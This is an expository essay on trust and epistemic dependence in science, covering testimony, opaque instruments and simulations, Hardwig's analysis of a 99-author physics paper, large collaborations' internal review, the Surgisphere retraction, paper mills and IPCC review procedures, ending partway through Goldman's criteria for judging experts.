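# Trust in experts and instruments in science when no one can check everything

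## What it means to take a scientific claim on trust

No scientist has examined all the evidence, tested all the instruments or read all the software behind the claims they use at work, and people outside science have examined almost none of it. Scientific knowledge therefore rests partly on trust in other people and partly on reliance on equipment. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and good reasons for belief, treat this as part of the old problem of what we can learn from other people's word. Philosophers of science also consider detectors, telescopes and computer programs, whose results researchers accept without having followed every step that produced them.

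### What checking one claim would take

For decades the standard health advice was to avoid eggs, because of the link between cholesterol and heart disease. Later research showed that one or two a day are safe, as the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) recalls in *Nullius in verba*. To hold that newer claim entirely on her own evidence, someone would need the data on who took part in the studies, what they ate and who later fell ill. She would need to test the laboratory analysers that measured cholesterol in the blood, the questionnaires on which people reported how many eggs they had eaten, and the software that stored the records and computed the results. She would also need to check the statistics, including how the researchers allowed for the fact that people who eat a lot of eggs may also smoke more or exercise less. Finally, she would need to check the earlier results the research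 relied on, such as the link between cholesterol and heart disease, and because each earlier study relied on others in turn, the checking would never end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who pointed out that most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show that the stars are immensely far away.

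Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, such as the cholesterol readings and the count of heart attacks. Testimony is any statement, spoken or written, that others accept on the word of its source. The term covers more than statements made in court. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) applies it to newspaper reports, a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis, and it applies equally to journal articles.

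A person is epistemically dependent when she has to rely on someone else's evidence for a belief because she does not have that evidence herself. In *Trust in Science*, the philosopher Kristina Rolin draws on Susann Wagenknecht's distinction between translucent and opaque dependence. When a heart specialist reads the egg study, her dependence is translucent, because she could have done the analysis but left it to colleagues. Dependence is opaque for a reader with no training in statistics, who could not have done the analysis even with all the files.

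Scrutiny means examining the evidence and reasoning for a claim, for example by working through the egg study's tables. Finding out who paid for the study is not scrutiny, because it examines the claim's source. Rolin draws the same contrast between first-order reasons (the evidence and its analysis) and second-order reasons, such as grounds for thinking the researchers honest and competent. Most people usually have some of each. Wagenknecht found that scientists in the research groups she studied seldom believed a colleague on trust alone. They asked questions, compared the answers with what they already knew, and ended up with a partial grasp of the evidence.

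An instrument is a device, procedure or program that turns an input from the world or from data into a reading that someone uses as evidence. By this definition, the blood analyser, the food questionnaire and the statistics program are all instruments. Anyone who uses one relies on auxiliary assumptions, which are claims about instruments, background conditions or data handling that a researcher needs before a result can bear on a theory. One such assumption in the egg study is that people remember, at least roughly, how many eggs they ate. If they don't, a finding of no harm might come from bad memories as easily as from harmless eggs.

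Researchers can test some of these assumptions by calibration, which means trying an instrument on inputs whose correct reading they already know, then adjusting the instrument or its error estimate. A laboratory calibrates its analyser with a reference sample containing a known amount of cholesterol. The laboratory usually takes that amount on the supplier's word, so it still depends on trust, but now in the supplier. The questionnaire has no such reference sample, or only a poor substitute.

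### Trust and reliance

A reader who accepts the egg study depends on both its authors and their analyser, but in slightly different ways. Most later philosophers who discuss the difference between trusting and merely relying start from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the moral philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting people means relying on their good will. In one of her examples, someone has deliberately poisoned food on a shop's shelves. The customers may keep buying because they have nowhere else to go, counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. Her other example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because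 they had only ever relied on him.

Trust, on this account, is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". It also involves giving the trusted person discretion. A parent who trusts a babysitter with her child lets the babysitter judge how best to look after the child. This discretion carries over well to research, where readers let researchers decide which records to exclude and which analysis to run.

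The part about good will fits trust in science badly, because the researchers who ran the egg study have never heard of most of their readers. Onora O'Neill raised a similar objection about medicine, that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, with no thought of good will. Relying on someone's good will is also not enough for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* relays Richard Holton's point that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim.

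The idea that trust involves expecting something *of* someone has lasted better. Katherine Dormandy (2020) illustrates it in *Introduction*, her overview of the literature, with a couple who take turns doing the dishes. A woman may expect that her partner will do them, because he usually does when she has worked late, without expecting it of him, since it is her turn. When it is his turn, she may expect it of him even though she predicts that he will forget, and only this second kind of expectation gives her grounds to feel let down.

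Trust is counting on an agent whom we can hold responsible and who can betray us. Reliance is counting on a person or thing to perform as expected, whether or not we can hold it responsible. If the researchers who ran the egg study made up their data, they betrayed their readers. If the analyser drifted out of adjustment, readers were let down but not betrayed, unless a technician noticed the drift and kept quiet, in which case the technician betrayed them.

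Trusting an author differs from relying on an instrument because fraud and faulty machines call for different evidence. We judge people's honesty by their motives, incentives and past conduct, and an analyser has none of these. An honest author can also report a bad reading that they believe. Some social scientists don't draw this distinction, because they think trusting people just means predicting what they will do and planning around it. Their view may appeal to a reader who only wants to know whether to eat the eggs, since a wrong result is equally wrong whether it came from fraud or a faulty machine.

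People also speak of trusting objects, as when climbers trust a rope. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat this as mere reliance. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step. On firm ground she walks without thinking about it, and if it gives way, her reaction is sharper than disappointment. Nguyen compares this reaction to the way people feel betrayed by their own shaking hands or failing memory. To trust a thing in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable, so that it becomes part of one's own functioning. This notion of trust is thinner than Baier's because it doesn't attribute motives or commitments to the rope or open it to moral criticism. The argument for it is partly that people are limited and can't get through the day while questioning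 everything they rely on.

Sanford Goldberg argues instead that when a product fails us, we are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that nobody designed the ground, and that a climber who wonders about an old rope cares what has happened to that particular rope, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Each view seems to fit some laboratory equipment. Goldberg's fits a new analyser with a factory fault, but after ten years of heavy use the analyser is more like the old rope.

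It is still simplest to keep the word "trust" for agents and to say that we rely on instruments. But the unquestioning attitude fairly describes how people treat a thermometer that has never given trouble, and it is hazardous because people don't look for faults in an instrument they don't question. Karen Jones, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, denied that we can trust machinery but allowed trust in agents "natural or artificial", which leaves room for dispute about whether an AI is an agent or an instrument.

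### Processes that no one can follow

Philosophers of science argued long before computers about whether a user has to know how an instrument works in order to learn from it, as Paul Humphreys (2009) notes in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He thinks computers changed the problem, and most people now discuss it in his terms. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to whether its output is correct. The analyser is opaque in this sense to nearly everyone who reads the egg study, though a patient enough reader might learn how it works. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the calculations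 are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. He argues that before the 1940s, theoretical scientists had no way to carry out part of their work through processes so completely beyond human reach.

Essential opacity remains no matter how much someone studies. It is easy to confuse with opaque dependence, which comes from a lack of expertise and could be overcome with some years of study.

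Florian Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, proposed a third level, fundamental opacity, at which no agent of any kind could ever know all the relevant steps. They set the levels out in logical notation. Let R mean that a piece of information *i* about the process is relevant, and K that agent X knows it at time *t*. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

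- opaque to X at *t*: ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K), or "there is something relevant that X does not know at *t*"
- essentially opaque to X: ∀*t* ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K), or "at every time, there is something relevant that X does not know"
- fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀*t* ∃*i* (R ∧ ¬K), or "for every agent, at every time, there is something relevant that the agent does not know"

Boge and Grünke's main example is the simulation software of ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The code runs to about a million lines, and translation into machine instructions may multiply that by a hundred. Presumably no person will ever review it all. But every line is written down, so a vast intelligence like the one the mathematician Laplace imagined could work through each step. Boge and Grünke conclude that simulations and machine learning are opaque because of human limits,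 not fundamentally. They are not sure that anything indisputably reaches the third level. Their best candidate is Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which a particle has a precise velocity that no conceivable experiment could reveal.

Scientific instruments were already partly opaque before computers. Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that even manufacturers know only up to a point how their measuring instruments work. Much of their knowledge consists of rules of thumb and practical experience, and the uncertainty grows when a laboratory connects parts from several makers. Physicists manage by repeatedly estimating these uncertainties and reducing them where they can. This suggests that people can learn from an instrument without following every step of its operation, since otherwise hardly anyone would ever have learned anything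 from one. A laboratory can see that its analyser gets the reference samples right without knowing everything that happens inside it, but it is harder to tell how far that success extends to samples unlike the reference ones.

### The ideal of thinking for oneself

Taking scientific claims on trust seems at odds with how science has often been presented to the public. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, adopted the motto *Nullius in verba* in its 1662 charter. The Society translates it as "take nobody's word for it" and says it expresses its Fellows' determination to verify all statements by appeal to experiment. In 1784 Immanuel Kant wrote that the motto of enlightenment was to have the courage to use one's own reason. One of his examples of immaturity was a person who has "a doctor who decides on my diet".

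Neither ideal was quite so strict in practice. The early Royal Society had a Curator of Experiments, Robert Hooke, to oversee demonstrations, but it also relied on other people's word, gathering information through letters managed by its Secretary, Henry Oldenburg. Sam Fleischacker's *Kant's Enlightenment* (2015) draws on Axel Gelfert's study of Kant's logic lectures to show that Kant put testimony on a level with experience in empirical matters. Someone who has never been to Rome can know from reports that the city exists. Kant made an exception for truths of reason, including mathematics, where he thought a person who merely accepts the result has not properly grasped it. He made a stricter exception for morals. On Fleischacker's reading, thinking for oneself about empirical questions mostly means thinking about which authorities deserve belief and why, which is a much more modest demand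 than checking everything and one that people can meet.

The stronger demand cannot be met because people lack the time, competence and access. Paulson remarks that a seventeenth-century Fellow could bring a new telescope or prism to a meeting and show it working, whereas science now depends on equipment that few people will ever see. Checking even one study properly takes expert work, and for a whole field the reading alone would take years. Even the scientific community leaves some results unchecked, Rolin notes, because reviewing takes time and delays other projects, and because scientists earn more credit for novelty than for repeating someone else's work. *Why Think for Yourself?* builds a puzzle from the fact that, for nearly any question, somebody else is better placed to find the answer. A person who cares about getting it right will usually do better to ask someone else.

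Paulson lists some things that people can still see for themselves. The constellations change with latitude, as they should on a round Earth. His fifty-year-old book on roses recommends pruning in mid-April, which is now off by a month. Such observations are useful but limited. The change in pruning time is some evidence that springs have become warmer, but it doesn't show why. Firsthand observation also doesn't always change people's minds. Some people who believe the Earth is flat have run experiments that detected its curvature or rotation, and then rejected the results.

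That leaves many beliefs resting on sources the believer has not checked. Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to hold such beliefs. Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs evidence, from observation and inference, that the speaker is reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that testimony gives some warrant in its own right. It seems right to accept a stranger's directions to the petrol station unless there is some special reason to object. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits that rule to simple matters within any normal speaker's competence and deliberately excludes expertise. The egg study goes well beyond such matters, so its readers need some positive grounds for relying on it.

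The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy, and either can occur without the other. People who gave up eggs on their doctor's advice may have been reasonable to do so even if the advice was wrong. An account of trust in science therefore has to explain when a belief based on unchecked sources is well founded, even though it may be false. For sources who are people, John Hardwig argued that it can be enough to have good reasons to think the other person has good reasons. His answer leaves open what such reasons look like when the source is a large group, and what could replace them when the source is an analyser, which has no reasons of its own.

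## A particle physics paper with 99 authors: why no author could vouch for all of it

In 1983 a team of 99 physicists published a short article on charmed particles, which are short-lived and contain a charm quark. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, reprinted the article's first page, with its list of names, and asked whether any of the physicists knew that the result was true. One of them, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, explained to him how the team had worked.

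### An experiment too large for anyone to do alone

At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, the team bounced laser light off fast electrons to make a beam of high-energy photons. They fired it into a bubble chamber, a tank of hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Charmed particles decay almost at once, so the physicists added a camera with sharper optics and searched the photographs for particles that had decayed within a centimetre of the collision. They excluded decays that could have had another cause, such as a photon turning into a pair of ordinary particles. Of 47 charm events, 37 remained. The team used these to calculate how likely a photon is to produce charmed particles. They had already published the particles' lifetimes from part of the same data.

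The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. By Bugg's estimate, people spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. For the analysis, the team split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events. In the West Coast group, 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on about a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years, far more than one physicist could work in a lifetime.

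No one person would have had the skills to do all the work, even if they had lived long enough. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not even have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. The few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and how to present it.

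Particle physics collaborations have since grown much larger. ATLAS and CMS, which each run a detector at CERN, published *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) with 5,154 authors. Only 9 of its 33 pages dealt with the research, and the rest listed contributors, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). It held the record for most authors until 2021, when a paper on Covid-19 vaccines overtook it, according to Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors*.

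The two collaborations, which had announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, put the particle's mass at 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), an uncertainty of about 0.2%. They got this number by fitting a statistical model to the particles' decays. The model had about 300 nuisance parameters, which are quantities that affect the answer but that nobody is trying to measure. About 100 of them described background events that can look like a Higgs boson. Most of the others represented possible errors in the instruments or the theory, such as a wrong estimate of how much material a photon crosses before it reaches the device that measures its energy. These parameters are auxiliary assumptions in numerical form, and presumably few of the 5,154 authors could have defended more than a handful of them.

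The physicists could test some of these assumptions by changing them. When they forced the number of Higgs decays to match the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, the mass rose by about 0.07 GeV, well inside the stated uncertainty. They also had two detectors that used different technologies. Each collaboration calibrated its own detector. The calibrations shared only a reference value, the known mass of another particle, and the effect of sharing it was negligible. Each collaboration also built its own version of the fit, but both used the same software packages. A calibration error in one detector was therefore unlikely to recur in the other, but a bug in the packages could have affected both.

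### How a collaboration checks itself

A collaboration reviews a paper long before a journal's referees see it. In 2011, when it had over 2,000 physicists, the CMS collaboration described its steps. A small group proposes an analysis to the people who run the relevant working group. When the analysis is far enough along, a review committee, usually of three people, questions the authors. The authors then freeze their documentation and give the whole collaboration two weeks to read it before a talk at which anyone can ask questions. Everyone who will sign the paper can also comment on the draft. CMS concedes that not everyone looks at everything, though it thinks the scrutiny is enough that no journal would reject the result. Physicists start signing papers a year after they join and stop a year after they leave, so a name on a paper may mean little more than that the physicist helped to build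 or run the experiment.

In Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper*, the physicist Hannsjörg Weber describes going through this process with a search for a rare event in which a collision produces three heavy bosons. His team did not look at the decisive data until the reviewers had approved the method, so that they could not adjust the analysis, even unconsciously, towards the result they wanted. They saw the signal a few hours after uncovering the data. The draft then went to the whole collaboration, and colleagues from outside that specialism misread the result in a way the team had never considered. The team spent another month on comments and revisions.

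The non-specialists were useful here because they did not know what the authors had meant. But they would probably not have noticed a badly calibrated photon detector. To catch an error like that, all the signatories depend on the few people who understand the detector, and this dependence is mostly opaque.

### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig begins with two people, A and B. A has evidence for some claim p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig thinks this gives B good reasons to believe p as well. B needs to know about A, and in particular whether A has carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. For example, a driver can believe a service station attendant who has checked the oil and says it is fine.

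In expert matters B is much worse off than the driver, who could have looked at the oil himself. Hardwig lists four deficits: B has not carried out the inquiry, is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, cannot judge the merits of A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig himself, after a losing struggle with freshman calculus, doubted that any amount of effort would get him to the evidence for relativity. He still thinks B's belief can be justified. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and they would become more so as the culture learned more, since each person would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence. This is a good reason to think second-hand justification must exist, but it doesn't help B tell whether he has it in a particular case.

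B can try to check on A by asking a third expert, C, just as a patient whose doctor recommends a cardiologist can ask other doctors about the cardiologist. B then has grounds for thinking that C is right to regard A as well informed about p. Hardwig points out that this doesn't make B independent, since he now relies on C too. The chain also has to end with someone who has the evidence, because no number of people deferring to one another can establish a claim.

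Hardwig concludes from this that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A person who insisted on intellectual independence in everything would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". B's objections may even be good, but only someone with A's training can tell. If A rejects an objection, B may have to accept that it fails even though it still looks sound to him.

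Hardwig allows B, the layperson, to refuse to defer to A, the expert, if B has grounds to think that A is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to B than to A's peers, who can examine A's arguments directly and find the flaw whatever A's motive. If the experts disagree, Hardwig's layperson has to suspend judgement or admit to choosing on non-rational grounds. Alvin Goldman later tried to fill this gap with tests for choosing between experts.

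Experts spend much of their own working lives in B's position. Hardwig describes most footnotes that cite other work as appeals to authority, and says that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and "something seems fishy". He sets out the structure of a joint result like this:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
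- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

If p is a result like the one about charmed particles, m might be a fact about the photon beam, n a count of the decays, and E someone reading the journal. Nobody on the list has all the evidence for p. Unless we deny that the physicists produced any knowledge, Hardwig sees two possibilities. One is that D and E know p without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the group knows p but no member does, in which case D should say "we know" and never "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but he suspects the group answer will be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires having the evidence for it.

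Philosophers still disagree about whether the group or its individual members know such a result. de Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, argues that when scientists depend on one another strongly enough, only the collective can meet the requirement that knowledge be justified. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, separates producing knowledge from possessing it, so one member of a collaboration can know a result that took thousands of people to produce. This distinction seems helpful because the size of the author list only shows how much work went into finding the mass of the Higgs boson, while what a particular author is entitled to believe about it depends on what that author has learned about the rest of the work.

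### Whether B has evidence

Hardwig's further claim, that B's reason for believing p is not evidence for p, has fared less well. He argued that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replied that B's good reason to believe A is itself evidence for p. Almassi also thought the claim created a problem for Hardwig's own account of science, because experts take much of what they assert from other experts. If such testimony is not evidence, experts often have no evidence for what they say, and B is wrong to assume that they do.

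Moretti argues the point with probabilities in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and K the claim that the expert has strong evidence for p. On the usual Bayesian definition, one thing is evidence for another if learning it should raise a person's confidence in the other. Hearing the expert raises B's confidence that the expert has evidence, so Pr(K|E) > Pr(K). Learning that the expert had evidence would raise B's confidence in p, so Pr(p|K) > Pr(p). These two inequalities alone don't show that E is evidence for p, because support does not always carry over in this way. Learning that an animal is a penguin raises confidence that it is a bird, and learning that an animal is a bird raises confidence that it flies, but learning that it is a penguin doesn't raise confidence that it flies, since penguins can't.

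A theorem by Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche gives a condition under which support does carry over:

- Pr(p | E and K) ≥ Pr(p | K)
- Pr(p | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(p | not-K)

The condition is that the expert's assertion must not count against p, whether or not the expert has the evidence. The penguin example fails this condition, because being a penguin counts heavily against flying even once we know the animal is a bird. An expert's assertion in natural science or mathematics normally meets it, and then Pr(p|E) > Pr(p). Moretti leaves out the social sciences, where a famous economist can make share prices fall by predicting that they will.

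Suppose B thinks p is 95% likely if the expert has strong evidence and 50% likely if not. Before hearing from the expert, B thinks there is a 30% chance that the expert has such evidence, which makes p about 64% likely. If the expert's assertion raises that 30% to 90%, and has no other bearing on p, p becomes about 91% likely. It would be odd to deny that B has gained evidence for p.

Moretti grants that Hardwig might have been thinking of evidence for the community as a whole. In that sense Hardwig has a point, since B's discovery adds nothing for the community to what A had already found out. Counting the 5,154 signatures on the Higgs paper as 5,154 pieces of evidence for the mass would be a mistake, because most of the signatories were relying on the same analysts.

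### What supports trust in a colleague

In 1985 Hardwig said little about what B's good reasons would look like, but in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he turned to the character of the witness. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, sets out Hardwig's conditions. The witness must be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of her own knowledge. Dishonest people make up data, and incompetent or careless ones get it wrong. The witness must also know her limits because someone honest and skilled can still go wrong by taking on work that is beyond her.

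Hardwig doubted that B can usually establish all this about a specialist in another field. He also thought that self-interest would often fail to keep scientists honest, because cheats are caught too rarely and the same people do not deal with each other often enough. Scientists therefore have "no alternative to trust", including trust in one another's character.

Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, thinks that this fits awkwardly with the formula about A and B. If B knows that A knows p, B doesn't need trust, because nobody can know something false and B can therefore infer that p is true. Kappel is more interested in a team whose members have too little evidence that their colleagues did their part properly, but no evidence that they didn't. He argues that they can still gain knowledge by trusting, which means being disposed to believe a source without working through an argument for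 its reliability. The disposition has to be discriminating, and the person has to drop it when signs of trouble appear. Kappel's argument relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, so it won't satisfy readers who think that a justified believer must be able to give reasons.

Critics often say that Hardwig makes trust blind, but they mean different things by the word. Some mean that a person who trusts an expert hasn't seen the evidence for the expert's claim, which Hardwig plainly accepts. Others mean that the person can't tell whether the expert deserves to be believed. In 1985 Hardwig required good reasons for believing the expert, but his 1991 paper is more open to this second criticism because by then he thought people often lack those reasons.

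The wider debate about testimony divides on the same question. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say B needs evidence that A is reliable, while anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say B has a default right to believe A unless there are signs that A is wrong. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, argue that this default right fails with experts because a layperson would not recognise the signs. If a stranger says it is five in the afternoon while the sun is directly overhead, anyone can see that something is wrong. Few people could name an observation that would count against a figure for charm production. Reductionism is also hard to apply to experts, because B can't check A's past claims against the facts if he can't establish the facts.

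Scientists who work together are better placed than either theory suggests. Susann Wagenknecht spent time with two research groups, one in planetary science and the other a molecular biology laboratory of about 35 people. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), she argues that much of scientists' dependence on one another falls between opaque and translucent. The scientists she studied questioned their colleagues and paid attention to how well they could explain themselves. Sometimes they watched them work or sought a second opinion. They also relied on institutions such as peer review, and on the convention that senior authors take charge of a paper. Personal trust grew slowly as they worked together. Wagenknecht acknowledges that one of the groups was getting on well, so she could say little about what happens when colleagues distrust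 each other.

These habits are better at revealing incompetence than dishonesty. Someone who doesn't understand her own method will usually struggle to answer a colleague's questions about it, but a careful liar may not. Rolin argues that scientists should look for evidence that a colleague is competent but assume that she is honest unless they have a reason to doubt it, partly because it is morally wrong to suspect a colleague for no reason. Rolin therefore agrees with the reductionists about competence and with their opponents about honesty. This view describes a good laboratory well, but the moral reason for assuming that colleagues are honest doesn't make dishonesty any less likely.

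### A result with one hundred steps

Suppose a result depends on 100 steps, each done by a different person and each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and any one of them would spoil the result, the chance that every step is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Someone could therefore have excellent reasons to believe each of the 100 people but poor reasons to believe their joint conclusion. Good reasons weaken along such a chain, but knowledge does not, because a known claim is true however many people have passed it on. For a 95% chance that every step is right without any checking, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

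If someone checks each step and corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of an error in a given step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that all 100 steps are right rises to about 90%. This large gain from imperfect checking helps explain why a collaboration would put its authors through months of review.

The gain from checking depends on the checks being independent of the work. A checker who uses the same faulty reference value as the person who did the step will get the same wrong answer and pass it. If half of all errors come from such shared causes and the check misses every one of them, it catches only 45% of errors, and the chance that the whole result is right drops to about 58%. Real experiments can tolerate more errors than this calculation assumes, since many mistakes are too small to matter. The Higgs measurement also had a second detector, which could expose some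 errors that everyone working on the first had missed.

### When the data come from one person

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying against Covid-19. It covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and linked the drug to a higher risk of death. Within days the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The patient records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. Neither his co-authors nor the journal's referees had examined the raw records.

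Other researchers soon noticed that the paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date, and well over a hundred of them signed an open letter asking to see the data. The co-authors arranged an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full records, citing confidentiality and its agreements with clients. On 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper, saying they could no longer vouch for the data. A second paper based on Surgisphere's records, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted by its authors the same day.

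The co-authors were in B's position. They were experienced doctors and could judge whether the analysis made medical sense, but they had only Desai's word for what the records were. Hardwig's physicists also relied on work they had not seen, but many people in several institutions had handled the photographs, and anyone making up events would have had to deceive close colleagues. With Surgisphere, every author and referee depended on a single source. The people who found the problem did not have the records either, but they compared one of the paper's figures with an independent public count. Wagenknecht's scientists did much the same when they compared a colleague's answer with what they already knew.

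The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* relays the view that senior co-authors are partly responsible for misconduct by someone they trusted blindly, even if nobody can charge them with it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that philosophers widely agree that collaborative science needs trust in people who can answer for what they do.

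Businesses called paper mills sell fabricated articles, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. They also found that a small group of editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled 1.3% of its articles but about 30% of those later retracted, which suggests that some editors were helping fraudulent papers get through review. In 2026 Baptiste Scancar and colleagues reported in *The BMJ* that they had screened 2.6 million cancer papers with a language model and found that about a tenth had titles and abstracts resembling those of known paper-mill products. Resemblance doesn't prove fraud, so the true share could be much lower.

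Such findings weaken the assumption of honesty more for readers than for colleagues. A scientist who invents data in a close-knit laboratory has to keep answering questions from people who know the work, while someone who has bought a place on an author list may never face any. A reader who knows only the names on the paper cannot tell the two apart.

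## Climate science: how someone outside a field can judge it without checking it

A member of the public who wonders whether people are warming the planet is in a harder position than a physicist in a large collaboration. She has no colleagues in the field to question, and the answer depends on thousands of studies instead of one experiment. The closest thing to a single summary of the whole field is the report on the physical science of climate change published in August 2021 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body. The report runs to about 2,500 pages and concludes that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

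### How long it would take to check a field

According to an IPCC infographic by Corinne Beurtey, the report had 234 volunteer authors, who assessed 14,000 publications, and 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments reviewed the drafts, sending in 78,007 comments over three rounds. The 234 include 36 review editors, who oversee the reviewing, so by the IPCC's breakdown only 198 were lead authors. The 14,000 is rounded. Chavelli and Connors (2022), in *Analysis of the WGI contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report*, counted 18,030 references in the chapters, or 13,487 after removing duplicates.

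Suppose a trained reader takes ten hours to check one paper. At 1,750 working hours a year, she would need about 77 years to check all 13,487. Ten hours is a guess, and probably a low one, because it allows for a close reading but not for getting the data and running the analysis again. The estimate also leaves out the years it would take her to train in atmospheric physics, oceanography, the study of ice and other subjects. The papers also rely on other papers. If each one cites just five that are new to her, she has another 67,000 to check, which would take about 385 more years.

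If the 198 lead authors divided the original reading equally, each would read 68 papers, which would take less than five months of full-time work. Everyone else still has to decide whether to rely on the lead authors.

### How the IPCC divides up the checking

The IPCC does no research of its own. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report begins with a meeting that drafts an outline for governments to agree. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected officials who run each working group choose the authors, aiming for a mixture of scientific views, regions and experience. The lead authors write a first draft from the available research. They must record scientifically valid views that conflict with the consensus. They also use set terms for uncertainty, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

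Outside experts then review the draft, usually over eight weeks. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, the IPCC accepts as a reviewer anyone who registers and shows a relevant qualification. The authors revise the draft and send it to both experts and governments for a second review. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment. Some chapters also have chapter scientists, usually people early in their careers, who according to the IPCC do extra fact-checking and compare findings from different parts of the report. Governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, but accept the chapters as a whole. The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can look up whether anyone raised a particular objection and how the authors answered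 it.

Government approval of the summary gives an outsider some evidence that it is reliable, because governments that stand to lose from emission cuts have accepted the same sentences as island states that fear rising seas. Oil-producing countries have sometimes objected to terms such as "fossil fuel", but their pressure is more likely to have softened the summary than to have exaggerated the danger.

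A more serious worry is the workload. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reports that between the 2007 and 2021 reports the climate literature grew by more than 500% and the number of review comments by 260%. The author teams grew far less, and they shrank between the last two reports. The 2021 report drew nearly 400 review comments per lead author, and each needed a written reply. Only 18% of the authors who answered the question said they had done a systematic review, which means searching the literature by a fixed and repeatable method. The others may have favoured papers they already knew. By Chavelli and Connors's measure, though, they don't seem to have favoured their own papers, since on average only 2.4% of a chapter's references had one of its lead authors as first author.

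### Goldman's five sources of evidence

These procedures are a reason to take the report seriously, but some critics of mainstream climate science also have doctorates and publications. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert herself. He thought that Hardwig had paid too little attention to the evidence a novice can get about which expert has the better reasons, and he listed five sources of it:

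- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

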